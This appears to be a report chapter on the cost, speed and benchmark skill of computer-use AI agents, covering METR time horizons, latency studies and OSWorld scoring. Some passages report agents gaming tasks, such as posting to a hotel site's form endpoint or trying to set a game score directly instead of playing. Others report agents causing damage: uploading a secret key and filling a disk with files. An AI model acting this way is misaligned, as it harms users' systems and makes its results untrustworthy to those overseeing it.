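The comparisons so far have been between different models on the same task. But agents are also taking on longer tasks, and a new ability may at first cost more than most buyers would pay. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time.

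METR tries to find the best a model can do, so it allows more spending on each model until the results stop improving. If newer models complete longer tasks partly because more is spent on them, the trend in time horizons overstates what is practical. Ord compares these results to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible regardless of cost.

To test this, Ord used a METR chart showing how a model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. He divided the budget by the time horizon, measured in the hours a person would need, to get an hourly cost. If a model needs a budget of $26 per task to reach a time horizon of two hours, its hourly cost is $13.

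Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot", after which the time horizon grows more slowly than spending. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that these percentages are somewhat arbitrary, but a cutoff is needed because METR ran some models far past the point where extra money helped.

| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
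|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on the same chart, and that rate hardly changes with the length of the task. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost nearly three times as much an hour as a person and still failed half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that real use of agents would fall increasingly behind METR's trend.

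He was cautious about the numbers because the chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. He also had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which would directly test whether that cost was rising.

### The reply to Ord

In 2026, a critic reanalyzed METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated the cost of each run from its tokens and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For each model, the critic then calculated the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon. The median was about 3% for recent leading models, and it showed no upward trend from older models to newer ones, even as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

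The critic also asked how far agents could get on a fixed budget. One curve gives the chance that a model succeeds on a task of length *t*. A second gives the chance that a successful run costs less than some fraction of the human price. Multiplying them gives

P(success and affordable) = P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

A model's affordable time horizon is the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given spending limit. From 2024 onwards, this horizon doubled about every three months, both with no limit and with spending capped at a thirty-second of what it would cost to pay a human to do the task. If rising spending had been driving the trend, the strict cap should have slowed it.

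The disagreement is mainly about Ord's division. The budget that gives a model a two-hour time horizon is not the price of a two-hour task, because successes on very long tasks also raise the time horizon. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to results on tasks of every length.

An agent might typically spend $1.30 on a two-hour job and sometimes complete an eight-hour job for $12. A tester who caps spending at $5 per task will count every eight-hour job as a failure. Those failures lower the fitted curve and might shorten the time horizon from two hours to one, even though the cap never interrupted a two-hour job. The tester would have to raise the cap to $12 to restore the two-hour horizon. Ord's method then divides $12 by two and gets $6 an hour, but the agent typically does two-hour jobs for 65 cents an hour.

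Something like this happened with GPT-5, which completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but reached a time horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10. The critic calculates that Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it is hard to trust even the direction of a trend in these costs.

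The critic seems right about this, because a budget is the most a run can spend, and most runs spend far less. But the critic's own analysis supports part of Ord's point. Once the budget passes $10, most of GPT-5's improvement comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, so the final gains in a model's time horizon do depend on expensive runs.

The 3% figure is also flawed because it leaves out failed runs. Among tasks of a given length, a model is more likely to succeed on the easy ones, which are cheap. The critic acknowledges this and offers two checks. Including the failed runs raised the ratio for some reasoning models, which run up high costs before they fail, but produced no upward trend. Costs were also well below a person's on tasks where models succeed 80% of the time, where this selection effect is smaller.

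We can roughly limit how much failures add to the cost. At the 50% time horizon, an agent fails once for each success. If a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles from 3% to 6% of the human price. Even if each failure cost five times as much as a success, the total would be 18%.

The more serious omission is the time people spend finding the failures. A two-hour task would cost $240 with an engineer at $120 an hour. Each attempt by the agent costs $7.20 at the 3% rate, plus $30 if somebody needs 15 minutes to check the result. Two attempts and two checks come to $74.40 per success, or 31% of the engineer's price. Free tokens would lower this only to $60. An agent that succeeded nine times out of ten, at the original token price, would lower it to about $41.

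### From programming to the screen

Both sides of this dispute rely on METR's tasks, which are mainly about software, and an agent can do most of that work by reading and writing text. In the earlier example with screenshots, fifty calls needed 43 times as much input as five, whereas a person doing ten times as many steps would cost about ten times as much. So the hourly cost of an agent that works from screenshots could well rise, as Ord feared.

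Caching removes most of that difference. With it, input on Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 6 cents for five calls and 66 cents for fifty, so ten times the work costs about 11 times as much, which is close to how the cost of human work grows. Other charges can make long tasks disproportionately expensive again. An OpenAI price list for GPT-6 Astra doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for requests with a long history.

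Better harnesses can save even more than caching. When the Salesforce team switched its agent from screenshots to files and commands, the cost of each fully completed OSWorld 2.0 task, including failed attempts, fell from about $350 to $29. Even then, without counting the cost of checking the results, the agent would save money only on tasks that take a $24-an-hour clerk more than 73 minutes.

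## Whether agents are getting fast enough

An agent that saves an employer money can still be too slow to use. If Ortiz is on the phone while the clerk updates the address, a three-minute wait matters more than 18 cents. Speed is also harder to improve than cost. Bai and colleagues report that ActionEngine, the system that turned recurring screen work into programs, cut the cost of a task by 92% but only halved the time, from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds.

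The steps of a task happen one after another. An agent can't fill in the form before it has opened the record, and it can't open the record before it has found the right Ortiz. A company with 100 addresses to change can run 100 agents at once and finish the whole batch far sooner, but each customer waits as long as before. The time for one task is roughly

time per task = *n* × (*m* + *e*)

where *n* is the number of rounds of looking and acting, *m* is the wait for the model in each round, and *e* is the time the machine takes to carry out the actions and return a screenshot. Extra chips let a provider serve more customers without shortening any single run. A provider can reduce *m* by letting fewer customers share a chip, but each token then costs more. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs at up to twice the speed for twice the price.

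*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed Astra at Carnegie Mellon University on 50 OSWorld tasks. At its low reasoning setting, Astra averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 rounds per task, or about 12.9 seconds per round for the model and 2.4 for the machine. If fast mode halved the model's time, the average task would take about 52 seconds.

Some screens change before Astra can respond, and cheaper tokens don't help with this. A notification that disappears after five seconds will usually be gone before Astra can act on it, and if it appears and disappears between two screenshots, Astra will miss it entirely.

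### How slow agents were in 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026; first released in June 2025) was the first detailed study of these delays. It timed each part of the loop as two leading open systems, Agent S2 and GTA1, worked on 39 OSWorld tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers thought a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds. Agent S2 needed more than 40 minutes to create a user account with restricted access, and GTA1 needed almost twice as long.

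| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 53% | 75% |
| Checking the last action, or choosing between plans | 34% | 23% |
| Finding the coordinates to click | 4% | 2% |
| Looking up similar tasks | 3% | none |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | 3% | 1% |

The agents spent most of their time on calls to large models, so moving the mouse faster would have saved almost no time. Those calls got slower as the history sent with them grew, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

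Mistakes added to the delay. When GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, its planner output the correct instruction, to scroll through the list of search engines, but a smaller model kept outputting coordinates near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this error for 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

Two computer science students worked out the shortest sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, checked each other's work, and carried out every sequence on the test machine. Abhyankar and colleagues compared these sequences with published runs from 16 agents and concluded that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

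That range isn't a direct count of steps. The researchers gave each agent an efficiency score:

score = average of (human steps ÷ agent steps) × (1 − share of the step limit used on failed tasks)

Failed tasks count as zero in the average, and the last term lowers the score again for steps wasted on them. The best agent completed 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6%, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.7. The 4.3 ratio comes from a stricter comparison that counts several human actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same screen. If the agent's failed runs used half of their allowed steps, its successful runs took only about 1.3 times as many steps as a person's. The timings are therefore better evidence of slowness than the step ratio.

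### Saving time inside the loop

In 2025, models spent most of each planning call processing input before they wrote anything. Abhyankar and colleagues expected caching to keep later steps from getting slower and to leave writing output as the main delay.

The stored computation also takes up memory, and five screenshots can require more than 80 gigabytes on a chip. Bai and colleagues describe a method, ST-Lite, that keeps only 10% to 20% of the stored computation. The model then writes 2.45 times as fast, but the whole job runs only 1.40 times as fast because processing new input takes as long as before. These figures imply that writing originally took about half the time, so even instant writing would only have roughly doubled the speed.

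Agents can also save time by giving the model less to process. SimpAgent, a system in the same survey, compresses each old screenshot into 64 tokens and needs 27% less computing in its language model. HiconAgent trims its history and cuts computing by about 30%. These figures measure calculations, and the time saved may be smaller.

Trimming can also create work. RegionFocus zooms in on promising parts of the screen so that the model doesn't have to examine all of it equally closely, but this made the average run 67% longer. Abhyankar and colleagues found that accessibility trees can also be slow to generate, taking between 3 and 26 seconds. In a word-processing task, giving Agent S2 the tree as well as the screenshot increased its steps from 21 to 50, the maximum allowed. In an image-editing task, adding the tree reduced its steps from 49 to 17. These results cover only one task per program,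 so they show that the effect varies but not which programs benefit.

Grouping actions, as the agent did when it searched for Ortiz, reduces the number of rounds. The students' shortest solutions for spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions, which they could group into 4.5 steps. For Chrome tasks, grouping reduced the average only from 5.8 actions to 4.3 steps, because a click on a web page often changes what the next click should be.

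Aggarwal and colleagues measured the benefit of grouping actions by restricting Astra to one action per response. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. The time saved also depends on how well the model plans each group. In one run of a task to tidy up a column of film titles, Astra entered formulas for successive rows, which took seven rounds and 97 seconds. In another run, it selected all the rows and filled them with a single formula, which took two rounds and 40 seconds.

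### Sending only the hard steps to a large model

Most steps are routine, so using a large model for every one wastes time and money. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni et al., 2026) uses a small model to run the task and calls a large one only when something seems wrong.

Two very small models monitor the run. One reads the agent's latest reasoning and actions for signs that it is stuck, such as repeated clicks. If it finds any, the large model takes over. The other monitor also reads the user's request and looks for milestones, such as opening the right customer's record. At each milestone, a large model compares the current screenshot with the one from the previous milestone and checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. If so, the small model continues.

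The researchers needed both monitors because agents fail in different ways. An agent may repeat the same steps, or it may open the wrong Ortiz record and then fill in the form correctly. The monitor that detects loops is more accurate, probably because repetition is easier to recognise than progress.

The cascade reduced cost by up to 74.6% and the wait per call by up to 45.8%, with a small loss of accuracy. But the agents often took more steps, so the time for the whole task fell by less. The table covers two of the model pairs the researchers tested, one on OSWorld and one on WebArena, which tests agents on websites. The last column multiplies the wait per call by the number of steps, assuming one call per step.

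| Test and model | Tasks completed | Wait per call | Steps | Approximate wait per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | 8.3 s | 22.4 | 186 s |
| OSWorld, small model with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 4.5 s | 25.2 | 113 s |
| WebArena, GPT-5.2 alone | 60.1% | 19.6 s | 9.9 | 194 s |
| WebArena, small model with GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 13.4 s | 12.0 | 161 s |

On OSWorld, a 46% shorter wait per call becomes a 39% shorter wait per task. On WebArena, the saving falls from 32% to 17%.

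### When a faster step makes a slower task

Shortening each round can make an agent slower overall if it then needs more rounds. Most test systems pause for two seconds after each action to let the program respond. Aggarwal and colleagues removed that pause and sped up the screenshots, which cut the machine's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

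The screenshots were taken too early. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" box, received a screenshot taken before the box appeared, and requested a second one 5.8 seconds later. Waiting a tenth of a second before the first screenshot would have been enough, but the model didn't request a wait.

Less reasoning can also make an agent slower. At its low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. At medium, it wrote more than twice as many tokens but took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through keyboard shortcuts.

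Checking whether an action worked also takes time, but may be worth it. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits the check into two stages. The model first describes what changed on the screen, without knowing what the agent was trying to do, and then judges whether the action worked. This raised success rates by about five or six percentage points on two tests and made tasks 13% to 16% slower. A clerk with a customer on the phone might prefer the faster version, but an employer running the agent overnight would probably choose the more reliable one.

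### How long tasks take now

On short tasks, the best agents are now about as fast as people. Astra took 89.5 seconds, compared with a median of 112 seconds for people in the original OSWorld study, although those people did the full set of tasks. Speed still differs greatly between models with similar skill. The open model Kimi K3, at its maximum reasoning setting, matched the score Astra got at its high reasoning setting but took 4.4 times as long.

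The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes. OpenAI's figures of roughly 40 minutes for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol come from simulations of the delay. The Carnegie Mellon researchers timed actual runs on 52 of the tasks:

| Model and reasoning setting | Time per task | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 15 minutes | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 21 minutes | 76.9% |
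| Claude Opus 5, low | 23 minutes | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 34 minutes | 59.9% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 80 minutes | 28.5% |

Astra was much faster here than in OpenAI's simulation. The two evaluations used different sets of tasks, and OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, so its runs may have included more reasoning.

Neither result shows that Astra works two, four or six times as fast as a person in these three cases. The human figure is a median for the whole test, while the agents' times are averages for parts of it. More importantly, those averages include runs in which the agent didn't finish the task.

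Even the best agents leave many of these tasks incomplete. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by a company that supplies AI training data, gives Claude Opus 5 a full-completion score of 44.3% at its maximum setting. Suppose an agent fully completes 44% of tasks that each take a person 96 minutes, and someone spends 15 minutes checking each result and redoes every failure from scratch.

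If the agent takes 40 minutes, the average job takes 40 + 15 + 0.56 × 96, or about 109 minutes, which is longer than the person would take alone. If the agent takes 15 minutes, the average falls to 84. In both cases, the person works for about 69 minutes instead of 96, so a slow agent can save labour while delaying the result. This estimate is pessimistic, because the person could often repair the agent's work instead of starting again.

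### Are small models faster?

Small models generate text quickly and cost little to run, so training one specifically to use computers might make agents both faster and cheaper. In August 2026, Yutori launched such a model, Navigator n2, with 27 billion parameters. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reports that the model earned a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task. That cost is less than a quarter of Astra's in the Carnegie Mellon runs.

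Yutori trained the model on more than 10,000 tasks, which other computer-use agents helped create and test. The model learned to switch between the screen, the command line and short programs. To rename 100 photos, for example, it can write one command instead of right-clicking on each file.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that the model needs many steps to do well. With a limit of 150 steps, it scored 45.5%, slightly below the 46.7% of OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. With a limit of 300, it scored 62.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 49.5%. Yutori supplied the results for its own model.

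Aggarwal and colleagues independently tested Navigator n2 on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 68% to 80%, depending on the reasoning setting, which is below the 85.3% that Yutori reports for a version of OSWorld. The two tests used different tasks, and the researchers had agents work through the mouse and keyboard, which may have disadvantaged a model trained to use commands directly.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Time per task | Rounds | Cost per task |
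|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator n2, extra high | 79.6% | 225 s | 17.6 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | 16.6 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | 5.9 | $0.53 |

Navigator n2 cost about a fifth as much as Astra but took two and a half times as long. It needed three times as many rounds, and its smaller size made each round only slightly faster, at about 13 seconds compared with 15 for Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Navigator n2 in less time for about the same price. At least on short tasks, a specialised small model is neither the only way to get cheap computer use nor the fastest.

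### Is the screenshot loop a dead end?

Steelman Labs argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) that larger models and more tokens are "a dead end" for real interface work. The company is developing a rival design, so it too has a commercial interest.

Steelman Labs' main complaint is that agents avoid the interface because they are bad at using it. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It read the website's code, found the address the booking form sends data to, and submitted the reservation there. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set a game's score to 150 directly instead of playing. The company argues that such workarounds take more reasoning than the clicks they replace and can have side effects the software's makers never planned for.

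The company cited the best full-completion scores at the time, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, as evidence that progress had been poor. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, more than double the earlier record. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, but on a revised version, which makes the comparison with the earlier score less certain.

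Opus 5 also did better on OSWorld 2.0 when it used more tokens. Raising its reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 64.9% to 68.9%, 73.1% and then 77.7%. Its full-completion score rose from 33.0% to 44.3%, with a dip along the way. The existing approach achieved more on these tests than the "dead end" forecast suggested.

A model can score higher by using better workarounds, so higher scores don't show that agents have stopped avoiding the graphical interface. The Carnegie Mellon results are more relevant because Astra scored up to 76.9% using only mouse and keyboard actions. But an agent limited to those actions can still open a command line on the desktop and type into it.

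Steelman Labs is more convincing about reaction time. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that people complete more than 95% of the time and models complete much less often. Some of these challenges require quick reactions, and an agent that takes 13 seconds to respond can't catch a moving target. Even ten times faster, it would still be slower than most people. Even the small model in the OSWorld cascade took 2.6 seconds per call when run alone.

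The company tries to solve this by having a large model plan while a separate, much faster one watches the screen continuously and controls the mouse. The company has published a demonstration video but no test scores, so there is little evidence yet that this works better. The approach would matter most for games, live video and other software that keeps changing. It would matter less for software that waits for input, such as a customer database. When an agent knows what to expect, it can also write a short program that watches for a notification and responds without calling the model.

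## How far agents' skill with computers has risen

A fast agent is no help if it changes the wrong person's address. Agents' skill has risen quickly since 2024, but the tests, harnesses and scoring methods changed at the same time, so the size of the improvement is easy to misread.

### From one task in eight to six in seven

The longest record of agents' skill with computers comes from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Each task starts on a machine prepared for it. For example, a spreadsheet may be open, with an instruction to fill every blank cell with the value above it. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks whether the resulting file or setting is correct, regardless of how the agent produced it.

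When *OSWorld* appeared in April 2024, people completed 72.4% of its tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done, so an agent that said this about every task would have scored about 8%.

By 2025 the test needed repairs. XLANG Lab, the research group at the University of Hong Kong that maintains it, had collected about 300 reported problems, including websites that blocked agents as robots. In July 2025 it released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The lab also tests agents itself under common settings, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results. These were the highest scores at various dates for single models working from screenshots:

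| Date of official result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a specialised model from H Company | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

An agent that could also run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, reached 90.2% in July 2026.

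OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human figure in the company's own tests in March 2026. It scored 75.0%, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, DevStyleR reported. Single models passed the human figure in the official tests in April.

That doesn't make agents better than an experienced office worker. The people in the original study were college students, and some probably had to learn the programs as they went. They also did the tasks before they were corrected, and might have scored higher on the corrected versions.

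### The same model with a different harness

Anthropic first reported a score of 79.6% for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The same model scored 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. The revision fixed the tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen and changed the limit on tokens per turn to 128,000. The gain of 5.8 percentage points, or about 21 of the 361 tasks, put Mythos Preview slightly above the newer Claude Mythos 5, which scored 85.0%.

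A harness can matter much more when a model has one serious weakness. OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks on its own. When researchers paired it with Jedi, a small model that works out where to click, it completed 51.0%. With Simular's harness, it completed 56.0%. So o3 could plan many of the tasks it failed on its own, and it probably failed them because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

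The score also depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A chart of the best scores over time therefore reflects both better models and more generous test conditions.

### Tasks that take more than an hour

OSWorld's tasks took the students a median of about two minutes. In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the original test.

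In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. One piece of evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. XLANG Lab hosts its own copies of 31 websites for such tasks, so the pages don't change between tests or block agents.

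The scoring checks an average of 27 requirements per task. At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified according to R&D World (2026), fully completed only 13.0% of the longer tasks.

Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Part of the reason is that the more requirements a task has, the more likely an agent is to miss at least one. If a task has 27 independent requirements, an agent has to meet each one 97.5% of the time to complete the whole task half the time.

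XLANG Lab found that agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of their activity. Some also caused damage while making progress. One agent uploaded a software project with a secret key stored in its files, and another filled the machine's disk with audio files after noticing that space was short.

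### Why 20.6% and 72.6% can't be joined into a trend

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score isn't directly comparable with the 20.6% from June, because it includes credit for partly completed tasks, comes from a revised version of the test released in August, and covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

Suppose a test has ten tasks with ten requirements each. An agent meets every requirement in two tasks and half of the requirements in the other eight. Its full-completion score is 20%, and its partial score is 60%. The testers then remove two of the half-finished tasks because they need the internet. The full-completion score rises to 25% and the partial score to 62.5%. Comparing the first full-completion score, 20%, with the later partial score, 62.5%, would make the agent's skill seem to have tripled, even though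 the agent hasn't changed.

Comparing partial scores gives a smaller rise, from 54.8% for Opus 4.8 to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and part of that may come from the change of tasks. Epoch AI charts only full-completion scores, so its chart doesn't mix them with partial ones.

The test version and grading method can change a score by as much as a new model does. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.2% in OpenAI's table, 75.4% in Anthropic's figures as Vellum reports them, and 77.7% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. OpenAI says Anthropic modified the tasks and grading. The scores span 7.5 points, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's 6.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's table.

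Anthropic reports that, on the August version, Fable 5 fully completed 36.1% of the tasks, Opus 5 completed 39.6%, and Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%. Their partial scores were 72.9%, 75.4% and 77.9%. If the changes to the test made little difference, the share of these long tasks that the best agent fully completes roughly doubled between June and September 2026, though it still leaves more than half of them unfinished.

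### Newer models on one version

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the best recent comparison. It gives five models' partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of OSWorld, and their scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial score | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 53.9% |
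| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 51.4% |

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 6.9 points higher here than on the August version, so it is safer to compare scores within the table. Between Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, the share of requirements left unmet fell by about a third, from 16.5% to 10.7%. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and gives no full-completion scores, which could be much lower.

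AutomationBench leaves more room for improvement, and scores there have risen faster. The previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 18.1% and 17.4%. The ranking also differs, with Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of every Claude model. OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work rather than computer use, so it is better evidence of whether agents can carry out office procedures than of how well they handle a screen.

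*Agents' Last Exam* also lets agents use the command line, write code or call APIs as well as use the screen. XLANG Lab notes that only 34% of the exam's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI reports 47.5% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but it used a revised version of the exam, so the lower figure doesn't mean that scores have fallen.

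### Aiming, dragging and knowing when to stop

ScreenSpot-Pro tests one narrow skill, finding a particular item in a screenshot of crowded professional software. GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets without using tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 76.9%. A modest improvement in accuracy can produce a much larger improvement on a long task. If an agent had to hit ten such targets in a row without retrying, it would succeed 47% of the time at Astra's rate and 7% of the time at Sol's. The difference is smaller in practice, because real agents can often see that a click has missed and try again, and most buttons are easier to find than these.

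Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Nvidia divided 305 tasks into 2,814 smaller goals in *OSWorld-Pro* to find out which kinds of action still cause agents trouble. Each task has about nine goals, which an agent has to reach in order, and involves 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling sample runs step by step. The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the runs of 14 models. Its judgments of whether an agent had reached a goal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, while two people working separately agreed 95.6% of the time.

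Claude Opus 4.8 did best, reaching every feasible goal in 77.7% of the tasks. The researchers also calculated how often each type of action made progress:

| Model | Clicking | Dragging and moving | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

Dragging is still harder than clicking for all four. To drag, an agent must get two positions right instead of one, and it can't correct its path midway if it sees only a screenshot taken afterwards. Wang and colleagues take the large improvement between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as a sign that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically on pointer movements.

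Strong agents also waste effort that a final score doesn't show. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to its current goal before completing the task. When a goal was impossible, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. A user pays for those steps even if the agent eventually reports that the goal is impossible.

The weakest agents miss buttons, but poor aim isn't the main reason that agents fail. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five tests. They set aside the runs where the test was at fault or the evidence was unclear, which left 122 genuine failures. Bad plans and missing or mistaken checks caused more of these than misplaced clicks and other errors of execution. For example, an agent may click accurately throughout and still fail because it opened the wrong Ortiz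 record and never looked at the customer number.

### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task in 2025 and concluded that almost half need little or no use of the graphical interface. An agent can complete about 15% using only the command line. In another 30%, it can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs. For instance, it can find out which spreadsheet is open and then fill the blank cells with a few lines of code.

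The scoring scripts allow agents to complete tasks by running code, and some agents do so even without being given a tool for it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a package for editing spreadsheets and use it to build a table of contacts. That works for a company that only needs the table. But a higher score may reflect better programming, which may not carry over to software that the agent can operate only by mouse.

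Other tasks test whether an agent guesses what the author meant. In one, the agent must align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about how clear the instruction was. In another, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and it fails unless it sets both times to noon, which the instruction doesn't mention.

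Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Another 10% or so depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible over time. The maintainers changed most of the test's instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% in the months that followed. Those corrections made the test fairer, but some of the apparent progress since then may come from tasks that agents could not have passed before.

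Errors in the OSWorld test matter more now that good agents make fewer mistakes. Of the 57 failed runs that Dong and colleagues checked, 10 (17.5%) should not have counted as failures. In eight, the agent had done what the user asked. The other two involved faulty tasks, including one that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

If an agent fails 40% of the tasks and 17.5% of those failures are due to bad scoring, its score is 7 points too low. If a better agent fails only 14% of the tasks but loses the same 7 points, half of its failures are scoring errors. Fable 5's 86.0% may therefore be close to the highest score possible on the test. However, Dong and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so they could not count cases where a script passes bad work. Epoch AI also found some of those. In one task, the agent has to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet,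 and the script would accept a zoom level of 10%, which would make the cells unreadable.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle an unfamiliar machine. OSWorld runs on one version of Linux with one desktop design. The open model MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and 10.1% on the OSWorld-Pro tasks that use other versions of Linux and other desktops. Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 83.4% to 75.7% overall, and scored 74.7% on the unfamiliar systems. The best agents' skill seems to be fairly general, while some cheaper models may have learned to use one particular desktop.

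### Is computer use catching up with programming?

METR expresses skill as a length of task, called a time horizon, which makes different kinds of work comparable. Its first results, in March 2025, showed that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added more tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set of tasks. The change in tasks also affected estimates for individual models, raising GPT-5's time horizon from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes, but the uncertainty range was from under 3 hours to about 12. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could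 not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

In 2025, METR also compared agents' time horizons in software with those in other kinds of work. Growth was similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly, and the one for computer use was much shorter than the one for software. Agents that could complete programming tasks lasting an hour or more were still unreliable at on-screen tasks that took a person a few minutes.

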